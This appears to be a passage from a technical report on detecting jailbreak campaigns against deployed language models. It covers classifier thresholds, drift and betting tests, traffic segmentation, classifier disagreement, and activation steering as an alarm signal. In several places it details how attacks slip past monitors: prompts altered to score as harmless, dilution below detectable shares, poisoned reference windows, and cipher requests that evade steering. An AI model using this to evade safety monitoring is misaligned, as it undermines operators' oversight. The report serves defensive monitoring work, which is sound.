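If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so the system should block an exchange that has a 98% chance of being harmless. The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm and gives the threshold as 1/5, when it should be 1/6.

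The rule assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of exchanges with a score of 0.01 are harmful. Attacks often make up a far larger share of training data than of live traffic, which makes the classifier's scores too high. Elkan shows how to correct for this. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and an exchange scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is an attack. In the example service, the overall odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this exchange fall to 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009%. An exchange would need a score of about 0.999 to have a true probability of 1%.

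That correction works only if attacks in live traffic resemble those in the training data, and new jailbreaks may not. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested safety classifiers on jailbreaks and found that their scores were generally less well calibrated for prompts than for replies. A threshold that works for ordinary misuse could therefore be badly wrong for a new attack.

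The harms of missed attacks and false alarms are also hard to estimate. They can differ between exchanges, so an operator might want a lower threshold for weapons than for spam. The harm from one missed attack may also depend on what else the same person has obtained, which the rule ignores because it treats each exchange separately. Even so, an operator can use the rule to check an existing threshold. If exchanges just above the threshold have a 0.5% chance of being attacks, the operator is acting as if a missed attack were 199 times as bad as a false alarm, and can consider whether that seems right.

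### Holding the flag rate constant

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to limit the number of flags. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) develops a way to do this for computer-security alerts. With a limit of one alert a minute on average, a well-chosen fixed threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute. A threshold that adapted to the data produced 0.43 alerts a minute and spread them more evenly.

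However, keeping the number of flags constant can hide an attack. Suppose 1,000 new attacks a day score above the threshold in the example. With a fixed threshold, the number of daily flags rises from 5,000 to 6,000. If the system instead always flags the top 0.05% of scores, it raises the threshold until only about 5,000 flags remain. The flag rate doesn't change, and about 1,000 exchanges that the system would have flagged the day before now pass, possibly including attacks.

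The cost-based rule would instead lower the blocking threshold when attacks become more common, because an exchange with a given score is then more likely to be an attack. An operator with too few reviewers could leave the blocking threshold unchanged and have the reviewers read a random sample of the flagged exchanges. If the threshold has to move, the operator should track its value and count the exchanges that score above a fixed reference level.

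### How large a campaign must be

With a fixed threshold, a campaign of attacks shows up in the daily flag count only if it adds more flags than ordinary variation would. If flags occur independently and at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000 flags a day, the standard deviation is about 71. A day with 300 extra flags would be 4.2 standard deviations above average, which would almost never happen by chance.

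The number of attacks behind those 300 flags depends on the classifier's true-positive rate. If it catches 80% of attacks, there were 375, but if the jailbreak lowers that rate to 2%, there could have been 15,000.

Real counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution implies. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) simulated the daily health data that English authorities use to look for outbreaks, such as calls to an advice line. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the simulated counts was up to four times the average, and some services had about twice as many reports at weekends. If flags had a variance four times the average, their standard deviation would double to about 141, and the extra 300 would be only 2.1 standard deviations above average. If a new product or a change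 of weekday regularly moved the count by 250, the extra 300 would hardly stand out.

An operator can predict some of this variation. One method that Noufaily and colleagues tested adjusts for the weekday, the month and public holidays, and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the prediction. It typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than methods based on seven-day totals, because the totals diluted a sudden rise, but it raised more false alarms than the best of those methods.

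Weekly totals are better for detecting a steady campaign. An extra 300 flags a day would add 2,100 to the usual 35,000, an increase of 11 standard deviations if the days were independent. Dobi and colleagues caution that successive days are often correlated, which reduces this advantage. Sequential tests such as CUSUM, which add up small excesses from day to day, can also detect a slow rise.

### Splitting traffic into segments

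A campaign is easier to see if the operator counts flags separately by language, product or type of harm. Suppose all 300 extra flags concern cybersecurity requests in one language, a segment that normally has 50 flags a day. The standard deviation of that daily count is about 7, so 22 extra flags would exceed three standard deviations, compared with about 212 across the whole service. But if the campaign were spread evenly over 100 such segments, each would gain only three flags a day, so the operator should keep watching the total too.

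However, each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. Under a normal distribution, which is close to the Poisson for large counts, a count exceeds its average by three standard deviations on about one day in 740. That is about one false alarm every two years with one chart, but more than one a day with 1,000 segments. The English health authorities analyse over 12,000 series. False alarms are more common in small segments because their counts are skewed. With an average of five flags a day, they are about four times as common. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that controlling false alarms in each stream of data doesn't control the errors among all the alarms together.

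One remedy is to raise the limit to about 4.7 standard deviations, which would bring 1,000 large segments back to roughly one false alarm every two years. The segment with 50 flags would then need about 34 extra flags to trigger an alarm instead of 22, still far fewer than the whole service needs. But as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out, stricter limits of this kind also suppress real anomalies.

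The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes this as well suited to large-scale monitoring. In the best-known method, the operator ranks the segments by how unlikely their counts would be on a normal day, starting with the most unlikely. With 1,000 segments and a target rate of 10%, the probability limit is 1 in 10,000 for the first segment, 2 in 10,000 for the second, and so on. The operator finds the lowest-ranked segment whose probability is below its limit, and raises an alarm for it and every segment ranked above it.

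A jailbreak that affects 20 segments at once is therefore easier to detect, because the probability threshold for the twentieth segment is looser, at 20 in 10,000. Segments often overlap, since the same exchange can count towards both a language and a product. When they do, the operator needs a version of the method that doesn't assume the counts are independent.

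## Laboratory tests of alarms on classifier scores

A new jailbreak that scores below the threshold doesn't change the number of flags, but an operator who stores every score can test whether the distribution of scores has changed. Researchers have tried several such tests in the laboratory, where they know when the traffic changes and can measure how long each alarm takes to go off.

### Comparing recent scores with normal ones

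The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For every possible score, it computes the share of each set that lies at or below that score. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

Suppose the reference window contains five scores, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, and the five most recent exchanges scored 0.02, 0.45, 0.04, 0.48 and 0.62. All five reference scores are at or below 0.09, but only two of the five recent scores are. The gap at 0.09 is therefore 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. No other score gives a larger gap, so the KS statistic is 0.6.

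Two sets of five scores from identical traffic would differ by at least 0.6 about 36% of the time, so a gap that large is weak evidence that the traffic has changed. Larger windows make the test much more reliable. With 100 scores in each set, identical traffic would produce a gap of 0.2 or more only about 4% of the time.

In live use, the system recalculates the statistic each time a new score enters the recent window and the oldest drops out. Repeating the test this often makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance, so the alarm level has to be higher than for a single test. Leong set it by running 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest KS statistic in each, and choosing a level near the top of those 50 values. In one experiment with windows of 100 scores, the alarm level was 0.292.

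A common way to monitor a language model that grades another model's replies is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

The KS test compares only scores, so it can't detect an attack that changes what users write without changing the classifier's scores. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. MMD takes the average similarity between pairs of recent exchanges, adds the average similarity between pairs in the reference window, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a recent exchange and a reference one. If both windows contain the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. If pairs within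 each window have an average similarity of 0.8 but mixed pairs only 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4.

Both tests depend on a clean reference window. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that if new observations keep joining the reference, those that arrive after a change make later ones look normal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured how attack queries in the reference affect an MMD test for customers who try to copy a language model by sending it many queries. With a clean reference, the test detected 59.7% of windows in which 5% of queries came from an attacker. It detected 31.0% when attack queries made up 1% of the reference. When they made up 5% of the reference, the test detected almost none of the attack windows and raised false alarms on 62.7% of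 clean windows, because clean traffic no longer matched the reference.

A frozen reference avoids this problem but becomes outdated as ordinary users change their habits. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments. An operator could label a random sample of the new reference before adopting it, but a sample of typical size could easily miss attacks that make up less than 0.1% of traffic.

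### Running totals and bets

A sliding window drops old scores, so it can miss a small but steady change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. After each exchange, it adds the new score and subtracts a fixed allowance slightly above the normal average. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. Ordinary scores keep the total low, while a run of unusually high ones pushes it towards the alarm level.

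An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average that gives older scores less and less weight. With a weight of 0.2, for example, the new average after each exchange is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest score.

A betting test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each score arrives, the system chooses the size of a bet, *b*. It then multiplies its wealth by

1 + *b* × (score − normal average)

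An unusually high score increases the wealth and a low one reduces it. If the average score hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth has no tendency to grow. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring continues. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence of a change.

The table shows all three methods applied to the recent scores from the KS example. The normal average is 0.04, the CUSUM allowance is 0.10, the EWMA weight is 0.2 and the bet size is 2.

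| Latest score | CUSUM total | EWMA | Betting wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 3.28 |
| 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.10 |

If the CUSUM alarm level were 1, the fifth score would trigger the alarm. The betting wealth is still below 20, but two more scores of 0.48 would raise it above 20.

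The same methods can work within a single conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to add up risk scores over several turns, since an attack that unfolds gradually may not look dangerous in any single turn. It first converts each score to log-odds, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 counts for more than the difference between 0.50 and 0.51.

The guarantee for betting tests holds only if the system chooses each bet before it sees the score and the normal average score is known. The first condition is easy to break in code. An intermediate version of Leong's software used the latest score to choose the bet on that same score. In a simulated fair game, it raised a false alarm in 40% of 500-step streams, compared with 0.7% after the correction. When Leong estimated the normal average from 500 scores, simulated false-alarm rates were 1.0% to 4.5%, depending on the classifier, compared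 with 0.0% to 0.8% when the average was known exactly.

A service that runs for years also needs a test that can start afresh. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that adds a new bettor with a stake of 1 at every observation. The alarm can use either the richest bettor's wealth, which is a form of CUSUM, or all the bettors' combined wealth, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts method. If the distribution under normal conditions is known, an alarm level of 10 million on the combined wealth makes the average wait for a false alarm at least 10 million exchanges. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day would then average at most about one false alarm a day.

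A test with a single bettor can take much longer to detect a change that comes late. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of one betting test grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. The test's betting method is designed to match the best constant bet over the whole history, which by then is mostly normal traffic.

### Leong's 800 runs

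Leong ran the largest test of these alarms on safety classifiers, using the KS test in 800 runs across four classifiers, five kinds of shifted traffic, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong trained to label text as harmful or harmless. The other two, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion), are language models built as safety classifiers.

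Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, standing in for normal exchanges, and then switched to 300 shifted prompts, most of them harmful. The first 100 or 200 scores were the reference window. Leong also ran the alarm on a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. A run counted as a success only if the alarm went off after the switch and did not go off on the control stream.

Leong later found errors in the detector's code and repeated all 800 runs with the corrected version. Of these, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. The average delay in successful runs was 39.7 exchanges with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

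The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them an alarm came before the switch, in 45 the control stream set one off, and in seven of these both happened. Every attack stream set off an alarm, but the test was easy because every prompt after the switch came from the shifted set. With a window of 100 exchanges, a delay of 40 means that shifted prompts already filled 40% of the window when the alarm came.

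False alarms would be a serious problem in a large service. Control streams set off the alarm in 5.6% of runs. At that rate, a service with 10 million exchanges a day, or 20,000 stretches of 500, would have about 1,100 false alarms a day. The 5.6% figure may also be unreliable, because Leong used some of the same harmless prompts to set the alarm levels and to check them.

### Why delays differ between classifiers

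The table shows the average delay in exchanges for each combination, with both window sizes pooled.

| Shifted traffic | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long, mostly harmless text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
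| Prompts altered to fool a classifier | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The altered prompts were the slowest to detect with DeBERTa and the fastest with Llama Guard. This can happen because the KS statistic depends on both how many attacks are in the window and how different their scores are from normal ones. Suppose the window holds 100 scores and the alarm goes off when the KS statistic reaches 0.3. If a classifier scores every attack above all normal traffic, 30 attacks are enough to trigger the alarm. If attack scores overlap so much with normal ones that a window full of attacks would reach only 0.4, it takes 75. Long delays therefore suggest that the classifier scored the new prompts much like ordinary ones.

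The likely reason for DeBERTa's result is that the altered prompts were designed to fool that classifier in particular, so some of them got low scores. Leong didn't establish why Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were slow on paraphrases. One possible explanation was that an alarm takes longer when a classifier's normal scores are widely spread. The correlation between spread and delay was 0.97 across the four classifiers but only 0.21 among six related versions of DeBERTa, so the first result probably reflected some other difference between the small models and the large ones.

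Flaws in the test data also affected some of the delays. The language model that paraphrased the harmful prompts sometimes refused, and its refusals went into the test set. They made up roughly 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts that Leong checked. The long texts were meant to hide harmful passages inside harmless ones, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each. This left no harmful passage in 200 of the 300 texts, so the alarm mostly detected padding.

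An operator should still expect the best settings to differ between classifiers and measure delays on the classifier it uses. The size of this effect is unclear, because particular pairings of classifier and shift accounted for 18.6% of the variation in delay among successful runs, but only 2% to 3% when Leong included the failed runs and assigned them long delays.

Leong compared the KS test with the other methods on a smaller set of 120 streams. The betting test detected every shift and raised no false alarms on 40 normal streams. In an earlier version of the paper, Leong concluded that the betting test was better at finding weak attacks, but had given it 500 reference scores and the KS test only 100. When both had the same 500 scores, the KS test was faster, taking 27.5 exchanges on average against 35.7 for the betting test. MMD also detected all 120 shifts, but Leong gave it only windows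 containing nothing but shifted prompts. MMD's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% across the four classifiers, based on 30 normal windows each.

### How much of the traffic must be attacks

In a live service, attacks are mixed with a lot of harmless traffic. Leong simulated this with scores modelled on DeBERTa's response to paraphrased harmful prompts. The KS test detected attacks in at least 80% of streams only once attacks made up about 20% of traffic. CUSUM and EWMA reached that detection rate at 4%, the lowest share tested, after 931 and 917 exchanges respectively. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 exchanges, while the KS test took 1,421 and missed almost half the streams.

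The simulation favoured all the methods by starting them at the moment the attack began. It also covered only one classifier and one kind of attack, with 20 streams for each attack share.

Even 4% is far above the likely share of serious attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 attacks make up 0.001% of traffic, and a new campaign of 1,000 attacks a day would make up 0.01%. Attackers would have to send over 400,000 exchanges a day to reach 4%.

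A running total can detect a smaller share of attacks if it runs for longer. The extra score from attacks grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, while random variation grows with the square root of that number. Cutting the attack share to a third should therefore make the delay about nine times as long. In Leong's CUSUM results, the delay at 4% was 10.6 times the delay at 12%, which is roughly consistent. By the same rule, a campaign at 0.01% would take about 150 million exchanges to detect, or 15 days of the example service's traffic. One at 0.001% would take four years. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume that ordinary traffic stays perfectly steady and ignore the higher alarm level that such long streams would need.

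Splitting traffic into segments can help. If all 1,000 attacks fell in a segment with 25,000 exchanges a day, they would make up 4% of it. Liu and colleagues' MMD test for model copying gave useful results at similar shares. With windows of 1,500 queries, it detected 59.0% of windows with 5% attack traffic and 93.7% of those with 10%, and raised false alarms on only 0.3% of clean windows.

But small segments take time to fill such a window. In a smaller comparison on five pairs of attack and normal traffic, the alarm detected 74.4% of cases with 5% attack traffic when using windows of 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% with windows of 100.

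Grouping exchanges by account could raise the attack share much further. Liu and colleagues detected every window that contained only attack queries. But they studied attempts to copy a model, which need many queries on related subjects. A person with a working jailbreak might send only a few harmful requests, or spread them over several accounts.

### False alarms from harmless changes

These tests can raise an alarm on any change in traffic, even a harmless one. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran them through DeBERTa. The KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using similarly mixed traffic to set the alarm level lowered the rate to 2.6%.

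Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa had scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts above 0.5, and Leong removed all of those before the test. The scores of the remaining prompts were still unusual enough to set off the KS alarm. A live service couldn't remove such prompts, so its false-alarm rate might be higher.

It is unclear whether CUSUM does better. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run of this experiment but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results. CUSUM worked better on weak attacks in the simulation, but an operator would need to test it on their own mixed traffic before relying on it.

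An operator can reduce these alarms by testing for harmful changes instead of any change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes raising an alarm only when a model's estimated error rises too far above its normal level. A burst of harmless poetry would cause no alarm if the classifier handled it correctly. But estimating the error requires some labels, and an audit sample contains so few attacks that a rise in missed attacks could take a long time to detect.

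It also helps to know what changed. Zhou and colleagues had a language model look at recent texts and propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seemed to have shifted. The betting test then bet on the answers. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The system learned to use a question about atmosphere and detected the change faster than tests with fixed measures. On real clinical notes drafted by AI, a test on embeddings was faster, but hospital staff found the questions more useful because they pointed to specific changes in the notes. Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, but a question such as "Does the user present the request as routine office work?" could give a reviewer a better starting point than a KS statistic.

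Li rescored a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals to detect changes in the classifier itself, which comparing users' texts can't reveal. Because the examples never change, any shift in their scores must come from the classifier. This method detected an unannounced version change in all 60 runs. After a change to the model's instructions that also set off the main alarm, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. The method suits an operator who rents a classifier from another company and can't keep the old version running for comparison. The examples need to cover the kinds of harm that matter, since their scores wouldn't shift if a change affected only kinds they don't cover.

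### When an attack fools the classifier

An alarm based on a classifier's scores can work only if the attack changes those scores. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts altered so that DeBERTa would score them as harmless. DeBERTa gave them scores of about 0.01, much like those of ordinary prompts. The KS alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The software had cut off the alteration in four prompts, which made the attack slightly easier to detect than intended.

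Llama Guard gave the same 22 prompts an average score of about 0.77, compared with 0.05 for normal traffic. But the KS alarm on its scores went off in only 14 of 40 runs, because 22 prompts are few compared with a window of 100 or 200. All 40 runs reused the same prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate.

Comparing the two classifiers' scores on each exchange is more sensitive, because a single large disagreement can raise an alarm. Leong tested this on 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored below 0.5. The gap between DeBERTa and Llama Guard was large enough to flag 37 of them, or 75.5%. When Leong added random text of the same length instead, the alarm flagged only 6 of 49, so it was not just responding to strange text.

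Text-Moderation flagged 46 of the 49, even though it has the same basic design as DeBERTa. Adding Llama Guard raised the total to 48, and adding ShieldGemma did not raise it further. In this test, a second classifier with the same basic design was still useful against attacks that had targeted only the first. Attackers who know about the second classifier can reduce this protection.

Disagreement can also produce many false alarms. Leong set the limit so that 5% of unaltered prompts would exceed it. If the same share of live traffic exceeded it, the example service would get 500,000 false alarms a day. A higher limit would reduce that number but would probably catch fewer attacks.

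Using a general-purpose language model as the second classifier produced fewer false alarms. Leong used a simpler rule that flags a prompt when the second model scores it at 0.5 or above and DeBERTa scores it below 0.5. On 1,000 harmless prompts, GPT-4o mini produced seven false alarms and GPT-5.1 produced six. GPT-5.1 flagged 46 of the 49 altered prompts, compared with 41 for GPT-4o mini. At the prices Leong paid, checking 10 million prompts a day would cost about $330 with GPT-4o mini and $3,000 with GPT-5.1. Either model would produce roughly 60,000 to 70,000 false alarms a day, which would still need another check.

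Disagreement between two classifiers can't reveal an attack that both miss. One of the 49 altered prompts passed all four of Leong's classifiers, and a jailbreak that disguises the meaning of a request could get past several classifiers at once. The audit sample is still the main way to find such attacks.

More complicated statistics can't make up for a poor classifier either. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning a series of scores into an alarm within a single conversation or reply. A simple threshold, set to limit false alarms, was about as good as more advanced sequential tests and often raised the alarm earlier. On red-teaming conversations, every method that used Llama Guard's scores detected fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. On a different dataset, with a classifier trained for the task, detection was close to 100%.

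A classifier can also fail without an attacker. Like a probe, a classifier that uses another model's embeddings may stop working when that model is updated. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by gradually altering the embeddings. A change of 1% to 2% was enough to make the classifiers fail. At the largest change tested, predictions made with high confidence were right only 36% of the time. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would therefore not detect the failure.

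### Recognising a new attack method

Even when a classifier catches an attack, its score doesn't show whether the attack method is new. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an alarm to detect new methods. They used 11 attack methods and held one back in each test as the new method.

The alarm uses the main model's internal activations. For each known method, it has a stored set of prompts and calculates how far a typical one lies from the centre of the set. For each new prompt, it finds the share of stored prompts at least as far from the centre. If that share is small, the prompt probably didn't come from that method. The evidence against the method is the negative natural logarithm of the share, which is 0.7 for a share of 50% and 3.0 for a share of 5%. The alarm averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and goes off if even the best-fitting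 known method fits badly three times in a row.

Each test stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched jailbreak methods halfway through. The alarm detected 45.8% of switches to a new method. A version that added up evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used one known method throughout. New methods were harder to detect the more they resembled a known one (the correlation between detection rate and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98).

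Qian and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks through two existing jailbreak detectors. Once the alarm went off, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter check. The share of successful attacks that were intercepted rose from 30.4% to 37.4% for one detector and from 39.7% to 47.1% for the other. The version with the longer memory raised these shares to 40.0% and 49.7%. The researchers assumed that the stricter check always prevents a harmful reply.

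These streams contained only attacks, so the results don't show how the alarm would perform on ordinary traffic. Flagged exchanges would be a poor substitute for the test streams, since only 1.6% of flagged exchanges in the example service are attacks. An operator could instead apply the alarm to attacks that reviewers have confirmed. But those would come from many people using different methods, and detection got worse when prompts from known methods interrupted those from a new one.

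## Laboratory evidence on steering strength as a sign of attack

If a steering system adjusts its strength for each prompt or token, an attack may change that strength even when it leaves the classifier's scores unchanged. The operator can therefore monitor the logged strengths as well as the scores, but how to interpret the strengths depends on the formula that sets them.

### Three steering formulas

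Each formula changes the model's state, meaning its activations at one token in one layer. The simplest design adds the same push every time:

new state = state + strength × vector

*AlphaSteer* (2025) gives this formula for making a model refuse, using a vector that points towards refusal. Because the steering strength is constant, the operator also needs to record the projection (how far the model's state already lies along the vector) before steering.

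A conditional push acts only when the state resembles a harmful request:

new state = state + switch × strength × vector

The switch is either 1 or 0. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which derives a second vector from the activations of harmful and harmless prompts and measures how closely the state's direction matches it. The switch turns on when the match crosses a trigger level and stays on for the rest of the reply. The logged strength shows only which prompts turned the switch on, so the operator should also log the match to see how close the others came.

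Capping leaves the state alone while its projection is in the normal range, and otherwise pushes it back to the edge of that range:

strength = max(0, limit − projection)

new state = state + strength × vector

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed capping to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. Their vector, the Assistant axis, points from the model's average activations when playing hundreds of other characters to its average activations in its normal role. A low projection onto this axis suggests the model has slipped out of that role.

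The invented example below applies all three designs to the same three tokens. The constant and conditional pushes both have a strength of 2, and the capping limit is 4. For simplicity, the conditional push acts only on tokens with a projection below 2.

| Token | Projection before steering | Constant strength | Conditional strength | Capping strength | Projection after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
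| First | 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Second | 3.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Capping steers two of the three tokens (67%), with a mean strength of 1.13 and a maximum of 2.5. The log should include all three figures because a long reply with one brief lapse has a low mean and a high maximum, while a reply that stays just below the limit has a low maximum but a share of steered tokens close to 100%.

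A system can also learn when to push. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, use the formula

strength = multiplier × max(0, weights · state + offset)

Training sets the weights and the offset, and the operator sets the multiplier. Capping is a special case where the weights are the reversed steering vector, the offset is the limit, and the multiplier is 1. The operator should log the multiplier separately, because otherwise a change in the settings could look like a change in the traffic.

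### Effects on harmful and harmless requests

Lee and colleagues tested conditional steering on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, a small model, it raised the refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, another small model, the rates rose from 19.3% to 83.3% and from 1.0% to 2.4%, respectively. Applying the same steering without the condition raised refusals of both kinds of prompt.

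Conditional steering did much worse against jailbreaks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it on seven kinds in *AdaSteer*. It raised the average refusal rate from 38% to 63% in Llama 3.1, but only from 41% to 42% in Qwen2.5 and from 30% to 34% in Gemma 2. None of the three models refused any requests written in a cipher. Zhao and colleagues explain that the condition separates openly harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas jailbreaks imitate harmless prompts. If steering stays off for that reason, the log shows a strength of zero for a successful attack.

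Their own system sets two steering strengths for each prompt. The push towards refusal is larger when the model's state is further from refusal, and the push towards compliance is larger when the prompt looks more harmless. With this system, the three models refused 92%, 92% and 86% of attacks. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compliance rose from 94% to 98% with Llama and from 86% to 93% with Gemma, but fell from 95% to 91% with Qwen. In comparisons of general answer quality, the steered models beat their unsteered versions 48% to 50% of the time, so they lost little ability.

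Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. The best settings for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied, so roughly a quarter to a third would still have worked with capping.

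Lowet and Kurzeja studied multi-turn attacks. Their best methods, which included small changes to a model's weights as well as learned steering, raised the attack failure rate by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from a constant push towards refusal.

In some designs, steering adds little to the detector that triggers it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used a probe to trigger steering towards refusal. The success rate of one type of attack fell from 98% to 5%, but returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe raised an alarm worked equally well. Logging the steering in such a system also adds no information, because the probe's score already shows whether steering was on and how close the prompt came to triggering it.

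### Strength as an alarm

No published study appears to have tracked steering strength across a service's traffic over time, so the idea that a rise in strength could reveal a new jailbreak is an inference from other experiments. Lu and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring projections on the Assistant axis in live use. An operator could apply CUSUM or the KS test to the mean strength of each exchange, but these tests would help only if attacks and ordinary requests were steered at different strengths.

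The closest test is in *TERM* (2026), which describes a defence that adjusts activations using an internal signal. *TERM* also tested a version of that signal as an alarm within single replies, without steering the model. With the alarm level set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts, it detected 64.9% of attack prompts by the fourth step of the reply and 77.3% by the thirty-second. A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large service. A simpler measure, based on how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, detected 45.5% and 75.1% at the same points, so the new signal's main advantage was earlier detection.

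Zhao and colleagues also published the average strengths their system selected. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on six of the seven kinds of attack and on harmless prompts. A more negative position means the state was further from refusal before steering.

| Prompts | Position before steering | Push towards refusal | Push towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks evolved by a search program | −75 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
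| Requests in a cipher | −72 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Requests in less common languages | −69 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Requests hidden inside another task | −65 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Requests in other encodings | −64 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Requests with an added string of characters | −26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | −46 to −41 | 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Ordinary instructions | −51 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

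Most attacks were steered towards refusal more strongly than harmless prompts were, but attacks with an added string of characters were steered at the same strength as harmless prompts, 0.08. An alarm based on steering strength would miss these attacks, even though their average position is far from that of harmless prompts. The strengths probably match because the system enforces a minimum. It also enforces a maximum, because extreme strengths can garble the text. Recording the position avoids losing information at either limit.

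The push towards compliance separates attacks from harmless prompts better. It averages at least 0.22 for harmless prompts and at most 0.10 for attacks, so a fall in this push might be a better warning than a rise in the other push. However, individual prompts could still overlap a lot despite the gap in averages. In Qwen2.5, attacks and harmless prompts also had similar positions along the direction that determines this push.

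Ordinary conversations can produce high capping strengths. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, the projection fell much lower, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. If a support group started recommending the service, the average capping strength could rise as it would during an attack.

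Harmless role-play causes the same problem, because the projection measures how far the model is from its usual role, not whether the new role is harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the usual one, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, most of them involving characters of this kind, the projection correlated with the rate of harmful replies to a later request at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The limit that worked best was also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so a steering strength above zero is common in normal use.

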